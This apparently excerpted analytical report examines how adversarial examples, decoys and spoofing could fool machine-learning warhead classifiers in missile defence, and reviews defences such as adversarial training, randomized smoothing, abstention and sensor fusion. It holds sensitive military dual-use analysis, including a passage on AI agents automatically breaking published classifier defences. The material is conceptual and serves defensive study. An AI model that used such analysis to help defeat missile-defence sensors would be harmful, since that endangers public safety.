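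One popular view is that the weakness comes from the training data. A network learns any pattern that helps it label its examples, including patterns that have little to do with what the object is. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, found a clear case in two networks trained to recognise human movements from radar echoes. When they took a recording of someone picking up an object and shifted all its velocities by the same amount, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. The networks had apparently learned to associate walking with overall speed and relied too little on the pattern of movement.

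### What the attacker knows and can reach

The success of an attack depends heavily on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. An attacker with full knowledge has a copy of the network and can calculate the most damaging change directly. An attacker limited to queries can submit inputs, see the outputs and improve the attack by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, designs a change that fools it, and hopes the change will also fool the real network.

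The substitute may resemble the real network closely or only loosely. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, distinguish three cases in a study of radar that recognises hand gestures. The attacker may know the network's design but have only similar data, have the exact training data but not know the design, or have only similar data and a similar design. A state planning to attack the United States would probably be in the third position, unless it had obtained the design or the training data through espionage.

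Such a state could hardly use queries. A 2023 review by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, points out that opposing sides know little about each other's systems and cannot exchange information while one is trying to identify the other. The attacker therefore gets no feedback to guide its changes. It may learn a little from public reports of intercept tests, but it can't fly large numbers of trial warheads past the radar in Alaska and see how each is classified. Most of the radar research in the review nevertheless assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target system.

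The attacker also needs a way to make the change. Ozbulak and colleagues identify three opportunities: when the radar produces its data, when the data travels to a computer, and just before the network receives it. Most experiments alter stored data, which corresponds to the last of these, and can produce striking results that an outsider could not reproduce. In one case, Ozbulak and colleagues changed the network's answer by altering only the filler that the computer adds to short gesture recordings.

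An enemy with that kind of access to a missile defence computer could delete the warhead's track, so it would not need an adversarial example. The more relevant attacker has to change the object in space, or the signals that reach the sensor, so that the sensor records the adversarial pattern. This is much harder than editing a file, because the pattern has to work despite noise, signal processing and a viewing angle that the attacker does not choose.

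### Adding echoes to radar images

The objects most like warheads appear in an early Lincoln Laboratory study, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated radar images of 715 cones, cylinders, domed cylinders and hourglasses. Their basic network identified about 90 per cent of the shapes correctly. Using full knowledge of the network, they found that the smallest change needed to alter its answer averaged about 2 per cent of the image's overall magnitude. This does not mean a 2 per cent change in the echo, because the images used a logarithmic scale. The calculation could also adjust each pixel separately, which a real object cannot do.

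Peng and colleagues tried to make the changes more physically realistic by limiting the attack to adding echoes of the kind that simple reflecting structures produce, rather than letting it alter pixels freely. They used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image. Their data were real images of ten types of military vehicle, from a US collection that researchers have used since the 1990s. They attacked eight networks, using 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly.

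An attacker with full knowledge of the network caused a wrong answer 54 per cent of the time on average by adding one echo, 77 per cent with two and 87 per cent with three. The vehicles were real, but Peng and colleagues calculated the extra echoes and left a real-world test to future work.

They also found that the smallest changes were the most fragile. One standard method, which searches for the smallest change that will work, fooled the networks 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time after ordinary smoothing of the images. The success rate of the attack that added two echoes fell only from 77 to 63 per cent. The tiny changes reported in some papers are therefore a poor guide to what would survive in a real sensor, and a practical attack would probably need larger changes.

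These attacks were designed for one known view of each vehicle. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) instead assumed an attacker who knew the network and the radar's technical characteristics, but not the direction from which the radar would look. They simulated four reflectors on and around each vehicle, arranged to work from as many directions as possible. The network then misclassified 69 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. With eight reflectors, it misclassified 82 per cent.

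When they placed the four reflectors at random, still covering every direction, the success rate fell to 7 per cent. Bright extra echoes alone did little, so most of the effect must have come from weaknesses in the network. The experiment is the best evidence here that an attacker could cope with an unknown viewing angle, but it was a simulation. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on synthetic aperture radar.

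### Range profiles and radar signals

A missile defence radar is more likely to rely on range profiles, the patterns of echoes along the line of sight. In *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that classified real profiles, both with and without knowledge of the network. Their deliberate changes degraded classification more than random noise did, as expected from the linear example. They also produced universal changes, single patterns that work on many profiles. Such patterns matter for missile defence because an attacker could not work out a new one for each radar measurement during flight.

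The examples in Gao and colleagues' review involve three types of aircraft. In one, small changes along the whole range profile made a network mistake an Antonov An-26 transport for a Yakovlev Yak-42 airliner. This attack was carried out only on stored data, and the study did not address how to produce the changes physically. Another attack, proposed for use with a jammer, altered only a few points in the profile. This is more realistic, but it did not allow for changes in the aircraft's orientation, to which range profiles are very sensitive. Gao and colleagues concluded that there was still no reliable way to produce radar adversarial examples physically.

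In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) used 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target, mainly to test ways of protecting a small network.

Two further studies are about recognising signals instead of objects. In Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, a receiver tries to identify a radar by the type of signal it transmits, and the radar's owner alters the signal to prevent this. The data consisted of three types of simulated signal.

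Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks meant to help cognitive radars recognise the type of jamming they face. The researchers simulated ten types of jamming because real military data is secret. They then made small changes to the signals to hide the jamming type from nine networks, each of which had correctly classified at least 98 per cent of the unaltered signals.

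Neither study involved building a transmitter, and neither shows that a network would mistake a warhead for a decoy. Xing and colleagues did simulate the delays, phase shifts and noise that a real signal would meet. The attack kept working through all the delays and phase shifts, but the test was easy because it started with 256 signals that had already succeeded and used the same network they were designed against. The two studies are more useful as evidence about transfer.

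### How well attacks transfer

The table shows how often the networks gave wrong answers under attack in five of these studies. The figures are not strictly comparable. The first row, for example, includes the 11 to 14 per cent of recordings that Czerkawski and colleagues' networks got wrong without any attack.

| What the network classified | Full knowledge | Transfer from another network |
|---|---|---|
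| Six human movements, real recordings | 100% | About 60% |
| Ten types of vehicle, three added echoes | 87% | 26% |
| Ten types of vehicle, four reflectors, unknown viewing angle | 69% | Up to 77% |
| Three types of radar signal, simulated | Close to 100% | Over 60% |
| Ten types of jamming, simulated | 85% | 67% |

An attack designed against one network can work on another because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, including unreliable ones. Networks with similar designs may share more weaknesses. Ma and colleagues note that most developers of radar recognition software start from existing designs, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess the design of the target network.

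Their own result of over 60 per cent may overstate how well the attack works. About half of the transfer rates for their two new methods are within one percentage point of 67 per cent. If the three types of signal were equally common, a network that gave every signal the same label would have almost exactly that error rate, because it would be wrong about two-thirds of them. The attack may therefore have made some networks useless without giving the attacker any control over their answers. That would still be bad for the defence, but an attacker who wants the warhead to rank below a decoy gains little if every object gets the same label.

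An average success rate can also hide large differences between types of network. Xing and colleagues designed changes on convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. These changes fooled recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, 77 per cent of the time, but fooled transformers, which compare all parts of the signal at once, only 53 per cent of the time. Changes designed on recurrent networks fooled transformers 43 per cent of the time. An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of network would therefore find the changes much less effective.

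Attacks often transfer from one network to another, but their success also depends on how the defence prepares its data. When Czerkawski and colleagues gave both networks a version of the signal that discards its exact timing, transferred attacks had little effect, and accuracy usually stayed at around 80 per cent or higher.

The substitute also needs suitable training data. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) examines an attacker whose only radar images are simulated, while the target network was trained on measured ones. With three added echoes, the attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time on average, and an improved method raised this to 35 per cent.

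In missile defence, the attacker may have better data than the defence, because it can measure its own warhead as often as it likes while the defence may have to train on simulations. Better data should help the attacker design a decoy, but it may not help much with a transfer attack. That attack works only if the attacker's substitute network makes the same mistakes as the real one, including any caused by poor simulations.

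### The infrared case

The evidence is weaker for the kind of infrared sensor that a kill vehicle uses. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier physical attack, from 2018, that used invisible infrared light against face recognition. This attack shows that infrared light can carry an adversarial pattern. It provides little evidence about a kill vehicle's classifier, however, because a face fills many pixels, while the kill vehicle has to choose between flickering points of light.

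The three features from Silberman's 1998 article are a better starting point. His sensor takes 100 brightness readings of each object. If an attacker can change every reading by up to 1 per cent, the mean intensity changes by at most 1 per cent, and the relative fluctuation by only about 0.01 to 0.02 under ordinary conditions. Small changes cannot add up as they did in the linear example, because an average gives each reading a weight of 1/100 instead of 1.

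The dominant frequency is more vulnerable. If the brightness varies almost equally strongly at two frequencies, a tiny change can switch which one is dominant. Sensor noise had a similar effect in Silberman's tests.

A neural network that received all 100 readings and found its own features could pick up more subtle patterns, which might make it more accurate. But it might also weight some of those patterns heavily, which would give an attacker more to exploit.

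The weakness would still be difficult to exploit. The attacker cannot set an object's brightness separately for each twentieth of a second, because the object's shape, surface and motion determine all the readings together. A slowly spinning object produces only fairly smooth variations. The attacker also doesn't know when the kill vehicle will start measuring, or exactly where it will be. A universal pattern, like the ones Huang and colleagues found for range profiles, would have to work whenever the measurement began.

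### What carries over to missile defence

Several features of missile defence favour the attacker. The attacker builds the objects that the defence has to classify and has time to measure them before the war. It also doesn't need to make its changes inconspicuous, as someone altering a photograph might, because no person views the images inside a kill vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret anyway. The attacker's ε therefore depends on what it can build, and a larger ε makes the attack easier. The attack also has to succeed only once, because every interceptor that relies on the same mistaken choice will go to the wrong object.

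The attacker's biggest problem is that it doesn't know the software. The program that the Missile Defense Agency tried on its radar at Clear contains 37 algorithms, so a change that fools one may not alter the combined result. If the agency updated the program's classification data, an attacker that had adapted its warheads to fool the old version would have to modify them, and they might already be mounted on missiles.

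That radar also produces much coarser data than the studies used. The vehicle images had a resolution of about 30 cm and contained thousands of pixels, each of which could contribute a little to the attack. An early-warning radar has a resolution of tens of metres, so a warhead fits within a single cell. Even at a resolution of 25 cm, a warhead a metre long covers only about four cells in a range profile. Small changes therefore have fewer measurements over which to add up in each look, although a radar that watches for many minutes collects a long series of looks.

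The viewing angle changes during that time, but repeated looks help the defence only against an attack that usually fails, and make things worse against one that usually works. Suppose a radar takes five independent looks at an object, labels each "warhead" or "harmless", and goes with the majority. An attack that succeeds on 26 per cent of single looks, like Peng and colleagues' transferred echoes, would win the vote only 11 per cent of the time. One that succeeds on 69 per cent, like Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors, would win it 82 per cent of the time. Real looks at the same object are not independent, so voting would probably change the success rates by less.

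A second kind of sensor is a better obstacle to an attacker. Changing how an object reflects radar waves may not affect its infrared brightness, so the attacker would need another change for the infrared sensor, and the two changes must not interfere with each other. If each change worked 26 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would work about 7 per cent of the time, or about 48 per cent if each worked 69 per cent of the time. The second sensor helps only if the defence requires the sensors to agree. If one dominates the decision, the attacker can concentrate on that one.

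The attacker would also have very few chances to rehearse. It can test an adversarial change on as many substitute networks as it likes, but it won't find out whether the change works on the real one until it attacks. A state might still include such a change if it was cheap, but depending on it would be a large risk.

Most of these obstacles become smaller if the software leaks. An attacker with a stolen copy would know which sensors and features mattered most, and could rehearse as often as it liked. In the vehicle experiments, attacks that added three echoes succeeded 87 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the classifier and 26 per cent of the time when transferred from another model. Those figures do not apply directly to warheads, but they suggest that secrecy protects a learned classifier a good deal, and that a defence that depends on it could fail suddenly.

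### Perturbations and decoys

An adversarial change, or perturbation, and a decoy can both make the defence shoot at the wrong object, but they work for different reasons. Whether the defence can recover depends on which one it faces. The error of any classifier has two parts:

P(error) = (1 − TV)/2 + extra error from the classifier's own flaws.

The first part is the lowest error that any software could achieve, and it depends on the total variation distance (TV) between warheads and decoys. A good decoy raises this minimum by making the objects more alike, and training cannot lower it. An adversarial perturbation mainly increases the second part. The objects may remain quite different, so a better classifier could in principle still tell them apart, although building one has proved difficult.

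A decoy also does not have to be small or subtle. It can be a balloon two metres across, and it can fool a neural network, Silberman's bell curves or a person studying a screen. Its designer has to know what the sensors measure but not how the software works, so a software update may not stop it. The attacker can check the resemblance on the ground with its own instruments, whereas it can test a perturbation only against its guess at the defence's network.

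Even an attacker that wants to exploit a flaw in the classifier may not need an adversarial example. In an earlier illustration, disguising warheads to look very different from what the defence expected made a classifier miss 84 per cent of them. The attacker needed to know only what appearance the defence expected. For these reasons, a decoy or disguise seems more dependable for most attackers.

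The experiment with randomly placed reflectors did not test decoys, because nobody had designed the random arrangement to make one vehicle look like another. Random placement succeeded only 7 per cent of the time and careful placement 69 per cent, but this does not show that perturbations work better than decoys. A fair comparison would give the same attacker a realistic decoy and a realistic perturbation, and try both against a classifier the attacker had never seen.

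An attacker could also combine better decoys with adversarial perturbations. Suppose the warhead scores 4 points above the nearest decoy, and the attacker can change each object's score by 1 point. Lowering the warhead's score and raising the decoy's would still leave the warhead ahead by 2. If the attacker first builds a better decoy that scores only 1.5 points below the warhead, the same changes put the decoy ahead by half a point. Tests that perturb only objects that look nothing like a warhead would therefore underestimate the danger.

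## Defences for learned classifiers and how well they hold

Researchers have been trying to protect neural networks against adversarial examples for more than a decade. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most published defences train the network on altered inputs, detect and reject altered inputs, or clean up each input before classifying it. A missile defence could also rely on features that are hard to fake, or use several kinds of sensor so that the attacker has to fool them all. Most of these methods reduce only the errors that come from a classifier's own flaws, not those that a good decoy causes.

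### Training on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small. Adversarial training instead tries to make the loss small after an attacker has made the most damaging change it can:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits this min-max form to Madry and colleagues. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack described in the previous section. A computer searches for a damaging change to each training example, trains the network to label the altered example correctly, and repeats this as the network changes. This takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack.

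*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much this protection reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. It compared 186 results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, with those of undefended networks. The table shows the most robust network for each set of images.

| Images | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
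| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range, or half that for ImageNet. Ordinary networks usually classify almost no images correctly under such attacks, so 75 per cent is a large improvement. But without an attack, the robust CIFAR-10 network makes almost 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one. Part of that difference comes from differences in the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, the robust ones were on average between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of attack. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may now exist.

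If an ordinary network gets everything wrong under attack, the robust CIFAR-10 network is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above about 7 per cent. A robust network would therefore be an easy choice for missile defence if attackers were certain to use the kind of attack it was trained against, but they may not.

Peng and colleagues tested this on radar images. They trained one copy of a vehicle-recognition network on images with small pixel changes, and another on images altered by their more physically realistic attack, which adds echoes. The table shows each copy's accuracy.

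| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on pixel changes | Trained on added echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Small pixel changes | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| One added echo | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two added echoes | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Three added echoes | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

Each kind of training helped a lot against its own attack and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when there was no attack. Neither helped much against the other attack, and training on echoes made the network far more vulnerable to pixel changes than it had been with no defence. Peng and colleagues trained with a quick version of their attack to save time, so longer training might improve the results in the last column, but it probably would not remove the basic problem, which also appears with photographs. *Auto-ART* cites a test of 16 defended networks against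 nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

The gain was much smaller for Lincoln Laboratory's simulated cones and cylinders. Goodwin and colleagues altered the radar signal before the computer formed an image from it, which is closer to what a real attacker could do than editing pixels. Training the network on the altered signals reduced its accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 per cent. It raised the average smallest change that would fool the network from 2.01 to 2.13 per cent of the image's overall magnitude, an increase about as large as the variation between training runs.

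No amount of training helps once the attacker can make the objects similar enough. Take the earlier bell-curve example, with readings that average 0 for warheads and 4 for decoys, and suppose the attacker can shift any reading by ε. It raises the warheads' readings and lowers the decoys', so the best possible error becomes

Φ(−(2 − ε)).

The error rate is 2.3 per cent with no attack, 16 per cent when ε is 1, and 50 per cent when ε is 2. A small ε therefore excludes most decoys, but if ε is large enough to include good ones, the network has nothing left to learn.

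### Guarantees within a radius

A network that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

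The method makes many copies of a measurement and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. The network labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

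where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that the network calls 90 per cent of the noisy copies "warhead" and 10 per cent "decoy". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst network that could have produced those percentages. With two labels, that network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90 per cent of the copies fall on the warhead side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the measurement, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The attacker has to move the measurement that far before "warhead" loses its majority. Most networks will tolerate somewhat larger changes, but nobody can prove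 a larger radius from the percentages alone.

A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. If an infrared sensor takes 100 readings on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that radius by changing every reading by 0.064.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the network has to classify noisy data. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 37 per cent at 1.0. A later method, used as a baseline in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), reached 64 and 52 per cent at the same radii. With no attack, that method was right about 74 per cent of the time, well below the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

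That baseline certified no images at a radius of 2.0. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the test can show with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. More noise would allow a larger radius but make more images unrecognisable. Sun and colleagues' method, which chooses the amount of noise separately for each image, certified 17 per cent of images at 2.0 but fewer than the baseline at 0.5 and 1.0.

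Certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to estimate the radius, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by the original method at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image with standard smoothing, and 23 seconds with their own method. However, a kill vehicle in flight would need only the most common label, not the radius. Finding that label takes perhaps 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000, so computing time is probably not the main obstacle.

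### Why a certificate does not cover a decoy

A certificate applies to small changes around one particular measurement. A new decoy or a disguised warhead usually produces measurements far from any that the engineers certified. Suppose putting a warhead inside a balloon raises each of the 100 infrared readings by 0.2. The new measurement is then a distance of 0.2 × √100 = 2 from the original, about three times the radius in the example, so the guarantee does not apply. The classifier may still give the right answer, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

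The software could calculate a new certificate for the balloon, but this would show only that the network's classification was stable. If the network classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as "decoy", the certificate has a radius of 0.64 whether or not the balloon contains a warhead, because the proof uses only the network's outputs.

The certificate guarantees that a very good decoy will be misclassified. If the decoy's readings are within 0.64 of those of a warhead whose classification is certified, the classifier will label it a warhead too. Adversarial training encourages the same behaviour without guaranteeing it. Ignoring small differences helps when an attacker has introduced them to fool the classifier, but it is harmful when they are the only sign that the object is a decoy. Engineers therefore need to know how small the real differences between warheads and decoys can be before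 they choose the radius.

### Attackers who adapt

Many defences looked effective until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by adding a random step, without correcting the network's mistakes. Standard attacks then fail, but an attacker who finds another way to search for harmful changes to the input can still fool the network.

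In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven relied on this effect and that the researchers found ways around all seven. A later study broke all 13 defences it examined. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that proved ineffective.

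Standard tests have caught some of these failures. According to *Auto-ART*, when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks with a fixed set of four attacks, robustness was often more than ten percentage points lower than first reported. But a fixed test can miss weaknesses in some defences. One recent type of defence gives the network extra "dummy" labels. The standard attack pushes the input towards a dummy label and counts this as success, although the defence has not failed. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that the usual tests have severely overestimated the robustness of these defences because they stop at this point, before trying attacks that might defeat the defence.

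The results are more mixed for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns added to part of a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily got past one defence, while another held up well. It attributes the second result partly to the difficulty of calculating gradients through a complex model. The second defence may therefore be weaker than it appears, because hard-to-use gradients also made the defences of 2018 look better than they were.

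Adaptive attacks used to require an expert for each new defence, but AI can now do some of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences. The best agent broke them 21 per cent of the time, and combining several agents raised this to 37 per cent in the final version of the study. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the figure would probably be higher today. Defenders can also use these agents to test a classifier far more thoroughly before they deploy it.

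In most of these tests, the attacker has the defence's code, which a state attacking the United States would probably not have. Engineers still need such tests to know how much they are relying on secrecy. The independent countermeasure designers that JASON proposed could run them if they were allowed to study the classifier as well as build decoys.

### Features with a physical meaning

Engineers can make a network less likely to rely on irrelevant patterns by giving it physically meaningful features or training it to estimate physical quantities.

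Goodwin and colleagues tried the second approach, training one version of their network to estimate the object's orientation as well as its shape, and another to produce similar internal descriptions for objects of the same shape, size and orientation. This raised accuracy from 89.6 to 92.1 per cent but hardly changed how easy the network was to fool. When they combined it with adversarial training, accuracy was 88.9 per cent and the smallest change that fooled the network averaged 2.24 per cent, the best result for robustness. Adding physical knowledge therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost through adversarial training, but the gain in robustness was again within the variation between runs.

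A very simple classifier may not need a separate certificate. If its decision boundary is flat, the smallest change that will alter its answer is

|score| / √(w₁² + w₂² + …).

In the earlier example of 100 radar samples with weights of size 1, an object with a score of 0.8 is only 0.8/10 = 0.08 from the boundary. The attacker can cover that distance by changing each sample by 0.008. If the classifier uses only the average of the samples, each weight is 1/100, and an object with the same score is 8 from the boundary. The attacker would then have to change every sample by 0.8.

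The simpler classifier is harder to fool with small changes, but it may be easier to fool with a decoy, which has to match only the average. The best features for the defence are therefore ones that are hard to imitate, such as the effects of a warhead's mass on its wobble or rate of cooling. An attacker may be able to fake even these for a single sensor. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes jamming that adds small simulated rotations or vibrations to a false radar echo. An infrared sensor would not detect that motion unless a real object produced it.

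### Unfamiliar objects and the option to abstain

Out-of-distribution detection means checking whether an object resembles anything in the training data before trusting the classifier's label. A simple version measures how far the object's reading is from the average for each known class. In the example with averages of 0 and 4, the software could flag any reading more than three standard deviations from both. It would flag the reading of −6 that the classifier had called a warhead with odds of 80 trillion to one, and it would wrongly flag only about one familiar warhead in 740.

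This check works much less well against anti-simulation, because it flags objects that look unfamiliar and the disguised warheads look like ordinary decoys. If the attacker disguised the warheads so that their readings averaged 3, as in the earlier example, the check would flag only about three in 100,000 of them.

An attacker who knows about the check can design a change that fools both it and the classifier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites an early study by Carlini and Wagner in which adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods tested.

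If the check flags an object, the software can abstain, or decline to label it. Suppose that warheads have an average reading of 0 and decoys an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the software divides them at a reading of 1, it calls 16 per cent of the warheads harmless. If it abstains on readings between 0.5 and 1.5, that falls to 6.7 per cent, but 24 per cent of all objects are left without a label. Whether abstaining helps depends on how the defence then handles those objects.

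If the defence then fires at every unlabelled object, the result is the same as moving the boundary to 1.5. The defence still misses 6.7 per cent of the warheads, but now fires at 31 per cent of the decoys instead of 16 per cent. Abstaining improves on an ordinary threshold only if the defence uses the delay to learn more about the unlabelled objects, for example by pointing a better radar at them.

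GMD has some time for this early in midcourse. Its operators could wait for another radar measurement, or launch an interceptor towards the threat cloud and choose the object later. Each delay leaves less time for the interceptor to reach the warhead, and no time for a second attempt if the first misses. The defence eventually has to treat the object as a warhead or let it go, and waiting too long amounts to letting it go.

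Declining to choose a target has no benefit in a kill vehicle's last minute of flight, because the interceptor has already been used and even a poor guess is better than flying past every object. The on-board computer could still use its uncertainty in other ways, such as sending its measurements to later interceptors if the system allowed it.

The attacker may also try to make the software abstain. If the defence has to treat every unfamiliar object as a possible warhead, a decoy only has to look strange rather than resemble a warhead. At four interceptors per object, 11 strange objects would use up all 44 of GMD's interceptors. Giving unfamiliar objects the lowest priority would save interceptors, but an attacker could then protect a warhead by making it look strange. A sensible rule would have to weigh how unusual each object was against the number of interceptors left, and the attacker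 could influence both.

### Recognising false echoes

Deception jamming is a form of spoofing in which a transmitter copies a radar's pulse and sends it back with a false delay or frequency. The radar then shows an object at the wrong distance or speed, or one that does not exist. Because a radar calculates distance from half the round-trip time, an extra delay of 10 microseconds makes an object seem 1.5 km farther away.

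Calatrava and colleagues survey ways to prevent, detect and reduce the effects of such jamming. A radar can vary its pulses so that an old copy does not match, although this can make the radar's own signal harder to process. It can also test for small differences between a real echo and a copy. These tests usually need a good statistical description of the signals, and they work less well when the real echo is weak compared with the jamming.

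Engineers have also trained neural networks to recognise different types of jamming. Calatrava and colleagues warn that these networks need a lot of training data and can fit one simulated environment too closely. Warhead classifiers have the same distribution-shift problem. Xing and colleagues showed in simulations with nine such jamming-recognition networks that jamming can be designed to fool them.

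Several radars in different places can instead detect false echoes by comparing their measured distances to the object. For a real object, all the distances fit one position. If a jammer adds the same false delay for every radar, the distances generally do not fit any possible position. False echoes from a single jammer are also much more alike from one receiver to another than echoes from a real object, which reflects differently in different directions.

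Comparing the positions that several radars measure for an object seems harder to defeat than a learned recogniser, because it does not depend on having seen a particular type of jamming before. But the radars have to observe the object at the same time, and matching their detections becomes difficult when there are many false targets. Calatrava and colleagues also describe research on jammers that work together against a network of radars. Comparing positions does not help against decoys such as balloons, because a balloon really is where the radars measure it to be.

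### Making the attacker fool every sensor

Combining sensors, or sensor fusion, is a good defence if the sensors make different mistakes. Suppose that a radar and an infrared sensor each mistake 10 per cent of warheads for decoys, and that the defence dismisses an object only when both call it harmless. The chance that both make the mistake is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the defence dismisses 1 per cent of the warheads. If ρ is 0.5 the figure rises to 5.5 per cent, and if ρ is 1 it is 10 per cent, so the second sensor adds nothing.

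Engineers can estimate ρ from tests, but the attacker can change it. Noise in a radar receiver has no effect on an infrared sensor, so errors caused by noise may be close to independent. But a balloon around a warhead can hide both the warhead's shape from the radar and its surface from the infrared sensor. Two sensors that almost never failed together in tests against simple targets could then fail together nearly every time.

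The rule for combining the two sensors' classifications also matters. Dismissing an object only when both sensors classify it as a decoy makes it harder to hide a warhead but easier to waste interceptors, because a decoy has to fool only one sensor to remain a target. If each sensor also mistakes 10 per cent of decoys for warheads, independently of the other, this rule keeps 19 per cent of decoys, or nearly four out of 20, compared with two for a single sensor. A rule that treated an object as a warhead only when both sensors classified it as one would keep about one decoy in 100, but would miss 19 per cent of warheads.

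Sensor fusion helps most when fooling one sensor makes it harder to fool the other. If a lightweight decoy needed extra weight or machinery to match a warhead's wobble as well as its brightness, each missile could carry fewer of them, even if each one fooled both sensors.

Peng, Goodwin, Xing and their respective colleagues all attacked networks that used only one kind of sensor, so their results do not show how often a radar and an infrared sensor would fail together. To measure that, researchers would have to test both sensors against the same realistic decoys, built by people who knew how the defence combined its sensors and were trying to defeat it.

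## False alarms and spoofing in launch warning

The United States uses both radar and infrared sensors to decide whether it is under attack. The military calls this dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects and so should seldom make the same mistake. The Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes it as a critical part of the system's design.

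### From a hot spot to a warning

Satellites first detect a hot spot, and software compares its infrared signature with those recorded from earlier missile launches. Other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Hart and Goldwater called it a continuing problem to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping it with irrelevant detections. Radar should detect a missile launched from a submarine near the coast within minutes. An ICBM takes several minutes longer to detect because it first has to rise above the radar's horizon.

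In 1980 warning data went to four command posts. One belonged to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, and another to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last step was a "missile attack conference", which would include the president.

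Hart and Goldwater counted these conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine ones and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America, which took place roughly once every four days. False alarms led to all four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

The Soviet Union relied less on its warning system. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a validated alarm would have led to a conference call among the top leaders. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would next have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. These are very hard to mistake, but a country that waits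 for them has to be confident that enough of its weapons will survive.

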